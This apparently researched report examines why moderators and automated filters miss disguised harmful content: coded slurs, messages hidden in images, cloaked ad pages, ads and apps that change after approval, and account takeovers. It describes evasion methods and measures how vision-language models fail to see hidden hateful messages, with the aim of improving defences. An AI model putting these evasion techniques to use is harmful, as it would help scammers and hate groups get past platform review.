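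The same model, Llama 3.3, also wrote definitions of the forums' vocabulary, which the specialists checked. When it had only the word and a general description of in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions for Incels were correct. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, 90.3% were correct. For Stormfront, 73.5% of definitions were correct when the model had ten posts. Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader often can't infer from context. Examples can also mislead, as they did for one term with a transphobic meaning, which all ten posts used literally.

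The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the gain from ten examples also matters for human review, because a reviewer usually judges one item at a time. The study also contains the closest thing to a test of people on coded vocabulary. In a pilot with 50 words from each forum, a researcher and a specialist separately judged whether each word belonged to the group's language. Their agreement was 0.76 for one forum and 0.79 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can evidently do this well, at least when they have studied the group, know which forum a word comes from and have ten examples in front of them, but reviewers seldom have all three advantages.

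### What reviewers know

Coded posts are hard to recognise partly because their meaning depends on what the reader already knows. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, distinguish two kinds of hidden meaning. A judge can find the first kind by noticing a pattern in the text, such as a remark that shows the rest to be sarcastic. The second kind depends on symbols that the judge has to interpret from prior knowledge, so two careful people can judge the same words differently. Sang and Stanton cite an earlier study in which even two expert moderators reached an agreement of only 0.46 on the same kind of scale.

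Reviewers first need to understand the language a post is written in. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists who build language tools or systems for detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand. Companies try to send posts to moderators who know the language, but language-identification software works poorly on these languages, especially when users mix them with English. Another specialist recalled that a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, when protests spread across countries with very different dialects and politics.

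Speaking the language may still not be enough. One interviewee described a word that means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another, so reviewers from the two regions would label the same post differently. Codes also change with events. A Swahili specialist said people spreading ethnic hatred favoured one word around Kenya's 2007–08 election, but by the 2022 election had replaced it with a phrase from a popular song.

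The people a code targets may understand it best. A researcher working on Tamil described labelling posts with a team of feminist activists, gender specialists and survivors of harassment. The team recognised an everyday word as an insult aimed at Muslim women, and comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a wider pattern of harassment. The researcher expected that the gig workers companies usually hire, mostly men, would have judged such comments harmless, but nobody tested this. These accounts are recollections from people who build the systems, and they don't measure how often reviewers are given posts in a dialect they don't know.

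Moderators who know a community well still disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. The logs covered five years up to November 2022. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators made opposite decisions on the same comment. This overstates how often people disagree with each other, because some of the moderators were bots. By one count, 87% of the disputes began with a bot's decision and ended with a person's. Usually the bot had removed the comment and the person reversed the removal. The figures for disputes between people alone are hard to reconcile, because human-only cases made up 54% of the disputed log entries, but only 8% of disputes began and ended with a person.

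Trolling, hate speech and brigading, in which users of one community converge on another, made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. All three often require a judgment about intent, as coded language does. Moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had, on average, been in the role 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices. It could also reflect rank, since the study treated the last decision as correct.

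They did not single out coded posts, and a code that every moderator missed would have caused no dispute.

### Coded posts that reviewers left up

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) follows two posts through each stage of Meta's review. The Board, which Meta created, rules on disputed moderation decisions. Both posts, from May 2025, used a monkey emoji to refer to Black people. One was a Facebook video from Brazil that reused a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. The other post was a comment on an Instagram video in which an Irish user condemned the racist abuse of a Black woman in the street. The commenter hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun"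 in the street, using monkey emojis in place of a word for people.

Meta's filters picked out both posts as possible violations. They then rated the Brazilian one harmless and could not confidently tell that the Irish one was in English, so they took no action. Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment, but Meta did not prioritise either post for human review. Some of those users appealed, and human reviewers decided that both posts should stay. The users then appealed to the Board. After the Board took up the cases, Meta's own specialists looked at the posts again, concluded that both broke the rules and removed them in July 2025.

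The specialists reached that verdict by reading the emoji in context. Many of the Brazilian players European clubs recruit are Black, and rival supporters had recently compared some of them to monkeys, so the monkey in the film scene stood for the players. The Irish comment echoed the abuse described in the video above it. The Board agreed and thought both violations were clear.

Meta blamed the reviewers' mistakes on ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with language and tools. A fault in its translation and routing systems had sent the Brazilian post to an initial reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta's internal guidance already listed the monkey emoji as a possible way of comparing people to animals, so a missing glossary entry can't explain the errors. The guidance also told reviewers to consider the main post and related comments.

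Meta told the Board that it now uses LLMs as a second check on some decisions, mainly about content that its systems have flagged for removal. It did not use them in these two cases. A check limited to such content would have missed both posts anyway, since neither had been flagged for removal.

In an earlier case, from 2022, reviewers who knew the language of a post still left it up. The post used an edited version of Disney's Pied Piper cartoon to portray ethnic Serbs as rats from the town of Knin. According to the Oversight Board, about 40 moderators decided that it did not break Facebook's hate speech rules. The Board wrote in its decision, which the legal database CYRILLA reproduces, that all of them spoke Croatian, the language of the caption, and that comments under the post showed viewers had understood the reference.

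The Board inferred that the moderators had read the rule as covering only explicit comparisons. Even Meta's policy team, when it finally removed the post, said the post had broken the spirit of the rule but not the letter. The moderators may have understood the cartoon. If so, more language training would not have helped. Meta needed a rule that clearly covered implied comparisons.

### Innocent and reclaimed uses

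Teaching reviewers more codes, and telling them to act on implied meanings, would also lead them to remove more innocent posts. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that for most terms in their glossary, the ordinary meaning may be more common than the coded one. When the Oversight Board examined 150 of the most popular public posts that used the monkey emoji, it found that most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users chose the emoji to dehumanise them, others to draw attention to racism, and others, who appeared to be Black, to joke about themselves.

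Even openly hateful words don't reliably show intent. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) describes a study in which people labelled tweets containing words from a hate-speech lexicon. A majority of labellers judged only 5% of the tweets to be hate speech, and they were unanimous about 1.3%.

Suppose that 1,000 posts in a review queue contain a suspect term and that 50 of them use it in its coded sense. A reviewer who removes all 1,000 catches every violation but also removes 950 innocent posts. A more discerning reviewer, who recognises 40 of the 50 coded posts and correctly judges nine out of ten innocent ones, removes 135 posts. Of these, 95 are innocent, so precision is still only about 30%.

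Automated systems already make this kind of mistake. The services in the *Lost in Moderation* audit tended to flag harmless posts that named a group, including replies that argued against hate. In one of the Reddit communities, a bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because four letters in the middle matched a banned term. A person can see at once that this removal was wrong, but would find it much harder to tell whether someone who uses a slur belongs to the group it targets.

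Some members of targeted groups have reclaimed slurs and use them with pride or affection. Their posts can look hateful to outsiders but be friendly to the people involved, which is the reverse of disguised content. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from three communities (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women) to judge posts containing a slur against their own group. There were 100 posts for each of three slurs, and six to nine people judged each set. They said whether the slur was used in a derogatory way and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming that the author did not.

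Agreement was low on every question. On a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0.80 counts as high, no score was above 0.33. Agreement was highest on whether the use was derogatory. Scores for whether to report the post ranged from −0.06 to 0.25, even though the question specified the author's identity. Interviews with seven of the participants suggested that their personal histories with the words account for some of the disagreement.

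Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's score for each post, from 0 to 1, with the share of participants who would report it. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when participants assumed the author was not Black and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black, so Perspective in effect scored every use of the word as if the author were not Black. For the slur against LGBTQIA+ people, the gap was about 0.3 whether participants assumed the author was inside or outside the group. For the slur against women, the gap was slightly smaller when participants assumed that a woman had written the post.

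Chance and colleagues recruited small groups through networks of AI researchers and do not claim that these groups represent their communities. Participants had no training in a platform's rules and saw only the text, without the author's profile or the replies. They might have disagreed less if they had seen more. But the results count against simply hiring reviewers from the group concerned and treating their verdict as correct, because such reviewers may still disagree with each other, even though they know things that others don't.

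A yes-or-no verdict hides that split. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of LLM moderation on 300 posts containing reclaimed slurs, acknowledges that a model can answer such a test correctly and still erase distinctions that matter to the people involved. A platform still has to decide whether each post stays up, often without knowing who wrote it. Reviewers who assume the author is an outsider will silence members of the group, while assuming the author is a member allows outsiders to use the slur and claim to belong.

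## Can reviewers miss harm in a picture or video they are looking at?

A slur or a swastika can be spread so broadly across a picture of a landscape that someone looking at it up close notices only the landscape. A reviewer who misses the message this way would have understood it at once if they had seen it, whereas a reviewer who doesn't know a code can read every word of a post and still miss its meaning. Several research teams have measured how often people and software miss messages hidden in images, but none tested a platform's own reviewers.

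### Fine detail and coarse shape

A picture contains both fine detail, such as the edges and textures of leaves, bricks and hair, and coarse shape, which is the broad pattern of light and dark areas. In an ordinary photograph both belong to the same scene, but in a hidden-message image the fine detail shows a harmless scene while the light and dark areas form a word or symbol. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example that became well known online. Up close it shows well-dressed people on a city street at night, but from further away their clothing spells "OBEY".

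Distance matters because the eye cannot resolve anything that takes up too small an angle. For normal eyesight the limit is about one sixtieth of a degree, and the angle is roughly

angle in degrees = 57 × size ÷ distance

Suppose a picture has a texture of leaves 1 millimetre across and hidden letters 5 centimetres tall. From half a metre away, each leaf spans about 0.11 degrees, nearly seven times the eye's resolution limit, so the viewer sees leaves. From five metres, the leaves fall below the limit and blur together, but the letters still span more than half a degree and are easy to read. Squinting or shrinking the picture on a screen removes fine detail in much the same way.

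Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, asked ten people to find digits, letters and Chinese characters hidden in pictures. Background detail drew their attention first. Then all ten, without being told to, squinted and looked from further away.

A reviewer who opens a picture at full size on a desktop monitor may see a hidden message less clearly than a user who scrolls past a small copy on a phone.

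### What people see

Qu and colleagues used an AI image generator to combine 62 hateful messages (23 slurs and phrases, and 39 pictures of hate symbols) with 30 harmless scenes, making 1,860 images. Three members of the research team judged every image separately, and the majority view counted. They first looked at the original and said whether they could immediately see a message. If they could not, they looked at blurred and shrunken copies.

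| | Hidden words | Hidden symbols | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images made | 690 | 1,170 | 1,860 |
| Message seen at first look | 248 | 783 | 1,031 |
| Message seen only in altered copies | 356 | 184 | 540 |
| No recognisable message | 86 | 203 | 289 |

The message was recognisable in 1,571 images, but the annotators missed it in 540 of them (34%) at first look. They missed 58.9% of the hidden words and 19% of the hidden symbols. Of the 829 images in which they had seen nothing at first, they could recognise a message in 65% when they looked at blurred or shrunken copies.

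Working reviewers could easily do worse than the annotators, who knew the full list of possible messages and that most of the images had been made to contain one. A reviewer has neither advantage and may never have heard of hidden images. But the first round recorded only what the annotators saw immediately, and they might have found more if they had kept looking.

The 34% also depends on how faint the researchers made the messages, so it doesn't estimate how often people miss hidden messages in images that circulate online. The researchers made the symbols stand out more than the words, so the results don't show that words are harder to spot. It is unclear how common such images are, but Qu and colleagues cite a 2023 report that people were already using them to spread antisemitic and neo-Nazi material.

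Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to a reviewer's situation in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*. They showed 114 people six posts, each combining text with a picture that hid a word, and asked whether each post was harmful, without mentioning hidden words. People judged 64% to 89% of the posts correctly, depending on how the word was hidden and what device they used. Four other people, who were told to look for hidden words in 300 posts each, read 96% to 98% of the words.

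The two groups did different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how much a warning helps. The first group also had some help, because each picture included a visible sentence with a missing word, which encouraged people to search the picture for it. Every post was harmful, so someone who flagged every post would have scored 100%. People did better on phones than on desktops, which would make sense if coarse shapes are easier to see in a smaller picture. But only 17 people used desktops, and the reported percentages are hard to reconcile with a group that small.

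Viewing time also seems to matter. The ten people in Tu and colleagues' experiment read 99% of the characters hidden in realistic scenes when they had unlimited time, but only 60% when each image appeared for one second. The 99% figure is somewhat high because the researchers had already discarded images in which the character was unrecognisable. Still, people can evidently find most hidden messages if they suspect one is there and have time to try different ways of looking at the image. A reviewer with a long queue of ordinary pictures has little reason to suspect a hidden message or to spend time looking for one.

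### What software sees

It matters more that reviewers overlook these images because automated filters miss most of them too. Qu and colleagues ran the 1,571 hateful images through six moderation classifiers, four of them commercial services from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The best, an open-source classifier called Q16, flagged 20.9% of the images with hidden words and 24.5% of those with hidden symbols. None of the other five flagged more than 4% of either type.

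Disguise explains only part of this failure, because several classifiers also missed the same messages shown openly on a plain background. Q16 flagged 70% of the plain words and 85% of the plain symbols. But Google's SafeSearch and one of Microsoft's two services flagged none of the 23 plain words, and OpenAI's service flagged only one word and one symbol out of 62 messages. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes similar failures on undisguised AI-generated pictures, including some that clearly show self-harm.

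Disguise explains more of the failure in vision-language models, AI models that take images as well as text. GPT-4o recognised every plain message as hateful but flagged only 2% to 3% of the hidden ones. The highest score among nine models was 10.2%, by LLaVA-Next on hidden words when told to examine the image step by step. That score may overstate what the model could see. The instructions warned it that the image was deceptive, which may have made it readier to answer yes, and when Qu and colleagues asked it to name the hidden message, it got only 1.5% of the words right. The models also did poorly at naming hidden digits, with a best score of 9.5%, so their difficulty was in seeing the shape, not in knowing what was offensive.

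Qu and colleagues trace the problem to the part of the model that processes images. In many of these systems, that part was trained to match pictures with their captions, which usually describe the obvious scene.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what Q16 and human reviewers would catch together. Q16 flagged 23.4% of the hidden-word images and 25.8% of the symbol images that the annotators recognised at first look. If a platform sent reviewers only the images that Q16 flagged, and the reviewers did as well as the annotators at first look, they would catch about 260 of the 1,571 images, or 17%. The annotators alone recognised 66% at first look, so most of the messages that a person would have noticed would never reach a reviewer.

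### Blurring the picture for the software

Since people find hidden messages by ignoring fine detail, Qu and colleagues tried removing that detail before the software analyzed the image. Blurring each picture and then increasing its contrast worked best, raising GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%.

All the images in that test were hateful, so it could not measure how many harmless pictures the software would flag after they were altered. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, added images with hidden digits as harmless look-alikes and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Guessing would score 50%, and detectors that relied on a single fixed alteration, such as blurring, scored at most about 60%. Some made hidden hate easier to find but also flagged many harmless images.

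Chen and Soydaner's system makes seven versions of each picture, learns which to rely on for that picture, and compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols. It scored 93.2%. On 1,170 test images, it missed 41 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones. Most of the misses were symbols, especially faint ones. Chen and Soydaner suggest human review for such cases, and reviewers would be much more likely to spot the harm if they saw the version of the picture that the system relied on. The library limits what the system can find, and the system did worse on families of symbols that were not in its training data.

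Newer general-purpose models did not solve the problem on their own. Tu and colleagues tested six models on harmless characters, first in plain view and then hidden in realistic scenes. They also tested two aids. One was Qu and colleagues' combination of blur and contrast. The other was Tu and colleagues' own method, which gives the model the original image along with three coarser copies. The table shows the percentage of characters that four of the models read correctly.

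| Model | Plain | Hidden | Hidden, with blur and contrast | Hidden, with three coarser copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 22.3 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 27.8 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 4.4 | 56.8 | 82.4 |

Blurring was much less useful here than in the earlier study, partly because the hidden characters varied in size. Heavy blurring that reveals a large character can destroy a small one, so several copies work better than one. The original picture also has to be included. When Tu and colleagues gave a smaller Qwen model only the blurred, high-contrast picture, its score on a test of ordinary questions about images fell from 47.5% to 9.5%. With the original and all three copies, it scored 46.5%. The extra images added about a third of a second to each answer.

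In a sample of Qu and colleagues' images, the same smaller model found 4.3% of the hateful messages unaided and 71% with the coarser copies. GPT-5.2 found only 27% with the copies, so a platform can't assume that an aid for one model will work with another. Shrinking the picture also gives uneven results. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) found in *SemVink* that 11 models recognised at most about 5% of hidden words and objects in 112 images, and between 91% and 100% once the images were much smaller. But a smaller model's accuracy fell from 17% to under 3% when Chen and Soydaner shrank the same images.

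The faintest hidden messages are hard to recognise even with purpose-built tools. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recover the hidden shape and passed the result to a vision-language model. The model's success rate rose from 6% to 60% on outlines of objects and from 3% to 62% on words. On the faintest images, it was 45% for outlines and 28% for words. On images from one unfamiliar type of generator, the model recognised fewer than 5% of the outlines.

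Part of the success with words came from guessing. When Liu and colleagues rearranged the letters of real words into anagrams, accuracy dropped by 23 to 35 percentage points across the methods they compared. A new code word would probably be harder to read when hidden than a familiar slur.

We found no test of hidden messages for the models released in late 2026. The nearest recent result is from *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on real photographs in which shadows, angles or backgrounds mislead the eye. GPT-5.5 answered 59% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61%. The photographs contained no hidden messages, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the same models would find one.

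### Videos that imitate a trusted format

A video can mislead a reviewer without any optical trick if it looks like something people trust. In 2017, parents and journalists drew attention to YouTube videos that looked like ordinary children's cartoons but showed popular characters in violent or sexual scenes. The episode became known as Elsagate, after a character in Disney's *Frozen*. Some of the videos reached YouTube Kids, an app for young children that relied mainly on software to choose what to show.

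The title, characters and opening seconds of such a video suggest children's entertainment. A reviewer who samples a few moments may see nothing else. Even one who watches the whole video has to decide who it is for, because an adult parody can use the same characters without breaking the rules. YouTube announced in November 2017 that it had closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos. It also began to age-restrict videos that placed family characters in adult scenes once users had flagged them, which kept those videos out of the children's app. In December it said that Google would have more than 10,000 people in 2018 working on content that might break its rules.

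We found no figure for how many of the videos a reviewer had watched and approved, so the case is better evidence that a familiar format can get past filters than that it fools people. More reviewers would help with videos nobody had checked, but not with those a reviewer had sampled and judged to be cartoons.

Extremists have similarly borrowed the look of news. In 2019 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *New York Times* that videos from the Islamic State group follow a particular format, which makes them easier for software to detect than hate speech in general. Changing the format removes that advantage. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, reported in 2020 that supporters of the group on Facebook had mixed its propaganda with material from real news outlets. Here too, no count was found of clips that reviewers had seen and approved.

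Extremist propaganda disguised as news is especially hard for reviewers to judge because platforms let journalists show extremist footage to report on it. A platform can allow a clip in a news broadcast and ban the same clip as propaganda, so the reviewer has to establish who made the video and whether the commentary is genuine. Treating all such footage as suspect can also remove valuable records. In 2017 YouTube's software removed thousands of videos that documented the war in Syria, some of which human rights groups were collecting as evidence of atrocities.

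## What if the harm lies outside what the reviewer is shown?

A reviewer who knows every code and studies every picture closely will still approve a harmful item if the harmful part isn't in what they are shown. More training or more time per item helps little. The platform has to collect the missing evidence, for instance by opening a web page as a customer would, checking an app again after its release, or looking at what an account has done over several months.

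### Pages that change with the visitor

In August 2017 Facebook announced new measures against cloaking. In *Addressing Cloaking So People See More Authentic Posts*, Leathern and Chang explained that a Facebook reviewer who clicked a link would be sent to a different page from someone who clicked it in the Facebook app. The pages that users saw often promoted diet pills, pornography or muscle-building scams.

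Facebook said it would ban advertisers and Pages that used cloaking. It had also expanded human review and begun using AI to compare the content its own systems received with what its app users received. Leathern and Chang reported that the company had taken down thousands of offenders within a few months, but they did not estimate how many remained.

Meta's current *Circumventing Systems* policy requires advertisers to give Meta full access to review every part of an ad, including the page it links to. A reviewer who can show that an advertiser hid that page therefore has grounds to reject the ad without finding out what the page sold.

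Cloaked ads kept appearing after 2017. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, confirmed at least six cases from August 2019 onwards. Thousands of Facebook users in Germany had seen the ads, and at least two people said they had lost money. Kayser-Bril's *Facebook enables automated scams, but fails to automate the fight against them* also reports that Facebook approved a cloaked test ad from AlgorithmWatch in about 90 minutes. Facebook took down some of the real ads within 48 hours, but others ran for weeks, even after users had commented that they were frauds. A reviewer could have used those comments as evidence without reaching the hidden page.

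Meta sued advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam on 26 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising. In the Vietnamese case, Meta alleges that the advertiser Lý Văn Lâm used cloaking to get around ad review. The ads offered deep discounts on goods from brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey. People who responded entered their card details, never received the goods and later found recurring charges they had not authorised. Meta did not say in its announcement how many of these ads ran, for how long, or whether a person had approved any of them.

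Meta also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former members of its Business Partner programme who had advertised ways around its enforcement. They claimed to help restore banned accounts and offered to rent out accounts that Meta already trusted. A reviewer who checks an ad from a rented account sees the good record of someone other than the real advertiser.

The direct defence against cloaking is to open the page under the same conditions as the people the ad targets. Security experts told AlgorithmWatch they saw no reason for Facebook not to run its ad checks from the country an advertiser was targeting. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a system for checking the outside links a website relies on. It recommends imitating several kinds of visitor and cites earlier work in which this worked.

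Honest pages also vary between visitors, so a difference alone doesn't prove deception. A shop may show prices in the local currency, and a news site may change between visits. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), an audit of websites that treat AI agents differently from other visitors, had to separate this ordinary variation from the effect of who the visitor claimed to be. Its figures for altered pages are lower bounds, because the auditors could not pose as the official visitors of every AI company. A platform has the same difficulty, since its imitation customers reveal cloaking only when the site takes them for real ones. The audit also suggests that replacing human reviewers with AI won't by itself solve the problem, because a site that recognises an AI system can show it a clean page too.

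The paper warns that the tools behind such an audit could help cloakers avoid detection. That is a reasonable argument for platforms to keep their methods private, but it means outsiders can't test the platforms' claims. Meta says its latest tools use AI to analyse cloaking and reject ads that use it sooner, but it gives no detection rate. The nearest figure comes from a system that looks for several warning signs at once. Meta (2026) describes how the system identified a fake sporting goods shop from its use of the real shop's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In wider testing, the system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%, but Meta doesn't say how many of those ads used cloaking.

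Checking what users see also raises a privacy problem. Facebook's 2017 comparison depended on observing some of what users of its apps received. A platform that collects and keeps this kind of information from individual users has a record of pages they visited, including medical or political ones. The platform can avoid this by making test visits itself, but those are easier to recognise.

### What the removal figures measure

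According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. People had reported the other 8%, about 13 million ads, before Meta acted.

The 92% covers only ads that Meta eventually identified, so it isn't recall, which would also count the scams that Meta approved and never recognised. The figures don't separate cloaked ads from scams that were plain to see, or show how many of the ads a reviewer had approved.

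Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) also cites a fall of more than 50% in user reports of scam ads over 15 months. This could mean that fewer scams reached people, but the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of scams if users lacked adequate tools for reporting them, as European regulators said on 3 December 2026.

The regulators' statement was part of a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, make reporting easier, exchange warnings with banks and train human reviewers to recognise scams. If it confirms its view, it can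 fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone rejected the findings and pointed to the 159 million removals, according to Markovic's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Both sides' numbers can be right, since Meta could have removed 159 million scam ads and still shown people millions of others.

Besides hidden evidence, a high threshold for blocking can let scams through. The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) summarises reports, based on internal documents, that Meta's systems blocked ads only when they were 95% certain of fraud. Under such a rule, ads with a 90% chance of being fraudulent would all escape automatic blocking, although nine in ten would be scams if the estimates were accurate. Cloaking makes this worse by hiding the destination page, which may be the evidence the filter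 needs to reach 95%.

The same documents suggest that concern about revenue limited enforcement. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* repeats a report that, in the first half of 2025, the team vetting questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta said this was not a hard limit. PPC Land reported an internal projection that roughly $16 billion of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025), the Reuters investigation that disclosed the documents, Stone, speaking for Meta, said this estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads. Santa Clara County in California, which sued Meta in May 2026, puts the annual revenue from scam ads at about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California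 County Over 'Scam' Advertisements* (2026). If the reports about the limits are right, showing reviewers the real destination page would help only where Meta was willing to act on what they found.

### Ads and apps that change after approval

In April 2025, shortly before a Canadian federal election, researchers in Toronto investigated scam ads on Facebook and Instagram that used the faces of Canadian politicians. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* describes what the researchers called "chameleon ads", which look harmless when they are approved and change later. One example in Meta's public Ad Library had six versions, four showing running shoes and two showing well-known politicians. Meta listed the ad as active from 14 March, but it had run for a total of only 22 hours over several weeks.

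The researchers believe that scammers also switch such ads back, so that a reviewer who follows up a victim's complaint finds only a picture of shoes. They did not observe Meta's reviewers, so they can't say how often this works. But Meta's own library listed all six versions of this ad, and a reviewer who saw that history next to the current ad could have judged the politicians' pictures as well as the shoes.

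A platform can therefore repeat its review when an advertiser changes an image, text or link, and attach each complaint to the version the user saw. To do this, the platform must keep old versions. Meta archives political ads but not ordinary commercial ones, and when it catches a scam it often deletes the Facebook page along with its ads. The researchers could preserve only their own screenshots as evidence. They want Meta to archive all types of ad so that investigators can study the ones it removes.

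Apple publishes more detailed figures on software that changes after approval. Its staff and automated systems review apps and updates before they appear in the App Store. According to Apple's announcement *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), software compares apps with one another, looks for complex malicious patterns and flags suspicious changes in updates, so human reviewers can concentrate on the submissions that most need their judgment. The table combines figures from that announcement and Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

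| App Store review in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 |
| Updates among the rejected submissions | nearly 800,000 |
| Submissions rejected for hidden or undocumented features | over 22,000 |
| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed from the store for any reason | 166,899 |
| Apps removed for changing after approval in order to defraud | nearly 59,000 |

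The apps in the last row had passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzles or calculators. They make up about 35% of all removals, if Apple counted removals the same way in both documents. Dividing the 22,000 rejections by the 59,000 removals would not give a success rate for reviewers, because the rejections are counted by submission and a developer can submit the same app several times. The rejections may also include submissions from honest developers who forgot to document a feature, while the removals include only deceptive apps that Apple later found. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* points out that neither Apple nor Google publishes independently audited fraud figures.

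In April 2026, Garrett Dutton, a musician from Philadelphia, was setting up a new computer when he downloaded a fake app for Ledger, which makes devices that protect cryptocurrency, from Apple's Mac App Store. He lost about $424,000 in Bitcoin that he had been saving for retirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Has a Fake Ledger App Problem* (2026). The investigator ZachXBT traced about $9.5 million in stolen cryptocurrency to the app. Apple told DL News that it had removed the app for "bait-and-switch functionality" and suspended the developer's account.

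Apple's explanation suggests that the app looked harmless to its reviewers, but doesn't show what they saw. If the app already used Ledger's name during review, checking whether Ledger had made it would have exposed the fraud without searching for hidden functions.

Some apps look different to different people without changing over time. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of Iranian app stores, found three such apps on Apple's store. Outside Iran, they appeared to be a simple video-sharing app, a web browser and a copy of Google Maps. For users in Iran, they became a popular classified-ads service, an e-book reader and an Iranian navigation app. Prominent Iranian technology companies had disguised them to stay on Apple's store despite sanctions. The hidden functions were ordinary, but a reviewer in another country could not see them in normal use.

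*Beyond App Markets* (2024), a study of underground apps promoted on Telegram, found 12 that had reached Apple's store under innocuous names and descriptions, including a pornographic app. All 12 were gone by the time the researchers finished writing, probably because Apple had caught them. Both research teams found the disguised apps by starting outside Apple's store. The intended users have to learn somewhere what an app really does, so a platform can look for disguised apps in the same places.

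The deciding evidence about Freecash, a rewards app, also lay outside the app. In 2026 TikTok withdrew ads for it after a report in *Wired*. MacRumors' *Apple Removes Freecash App From App Store After Months of Data Harvesting* (2026) reports that Apple kept the app in its store until the news site TechCrunch asked about it in April, then removed it for breaking rules on scams and misleading marketing. Almedia, the company behind Freecash, denied deceptive marketing and said its apps regularly passed review. But a reviewer who tests an app doesn't necessarily see how its owner advertises it on TikTok, so passing review was weak evidence that the marketing was honest.

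Apple restored the app on 17 June, about two months after removing it, according to PPC Land (2026). That doesn't prove the removal was a mistake, since a company can change its practices, but the interruption affected a service with 80 million registered users.

Repeated review also delays honest developers. Some of the 387,087 submissions that Apple approved after a rejection will have contained real faults that the developer fixed, and others may have been acceptable from the start, but Apple doesn't count the two groups separately. A delay can leave users without a fix they need, and every repeat check takes reviewers away from new items. It makes sense to recheck changes that could make a harmless item harmful, such as a new payment page, and to let spelling corrections through. But checking updates isn't enough for apps like the three Iranian ones, whose disguise doesn't depend on an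 update. The platform has to test the released app as its users see it.

### Harm that appears only across many items

A reviewer can have complete and accurate information about one item but not see the other items needed to understand it. Meta gives an example in its 2026 announcement that AI will take on more enforcement work. Someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. According to Meta, each of these actions would look harmless "in isolation" to a person reviewing the account, but an AI system recognised an account takeover and stopped it.

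Some invented numbers show why the combination matters. Suppose that one login in 10,000 is a takeover. A new location is 20 times as common in takeovers as in ordinary logins, a password change 15 times and a profile edit 10 times. Any one of these signs raises the chance of a takeover to 0.2% at most, which is too little to act on. If the signs are independent, all three together multiply the odds by

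20 × 15 × 10 = 3,000

and the chance rises to about 23%. In practice it would be lower, because the signs also occur together for innocent reasons. Someone who moves abroad may well change a password and update a profile in the same week.

Even at 23%, closing accounts would shut out more than three rightful owners for every thief. Asking users to confirm their identity would do less damage. Meta describes one success and doesn't say how many takeovers the system misses or how many owners it locks out. A person who saw all three changes on one timeline might also have recognised the takeover. The example is therefore better evidence for showing related events together than for preferring software to people.

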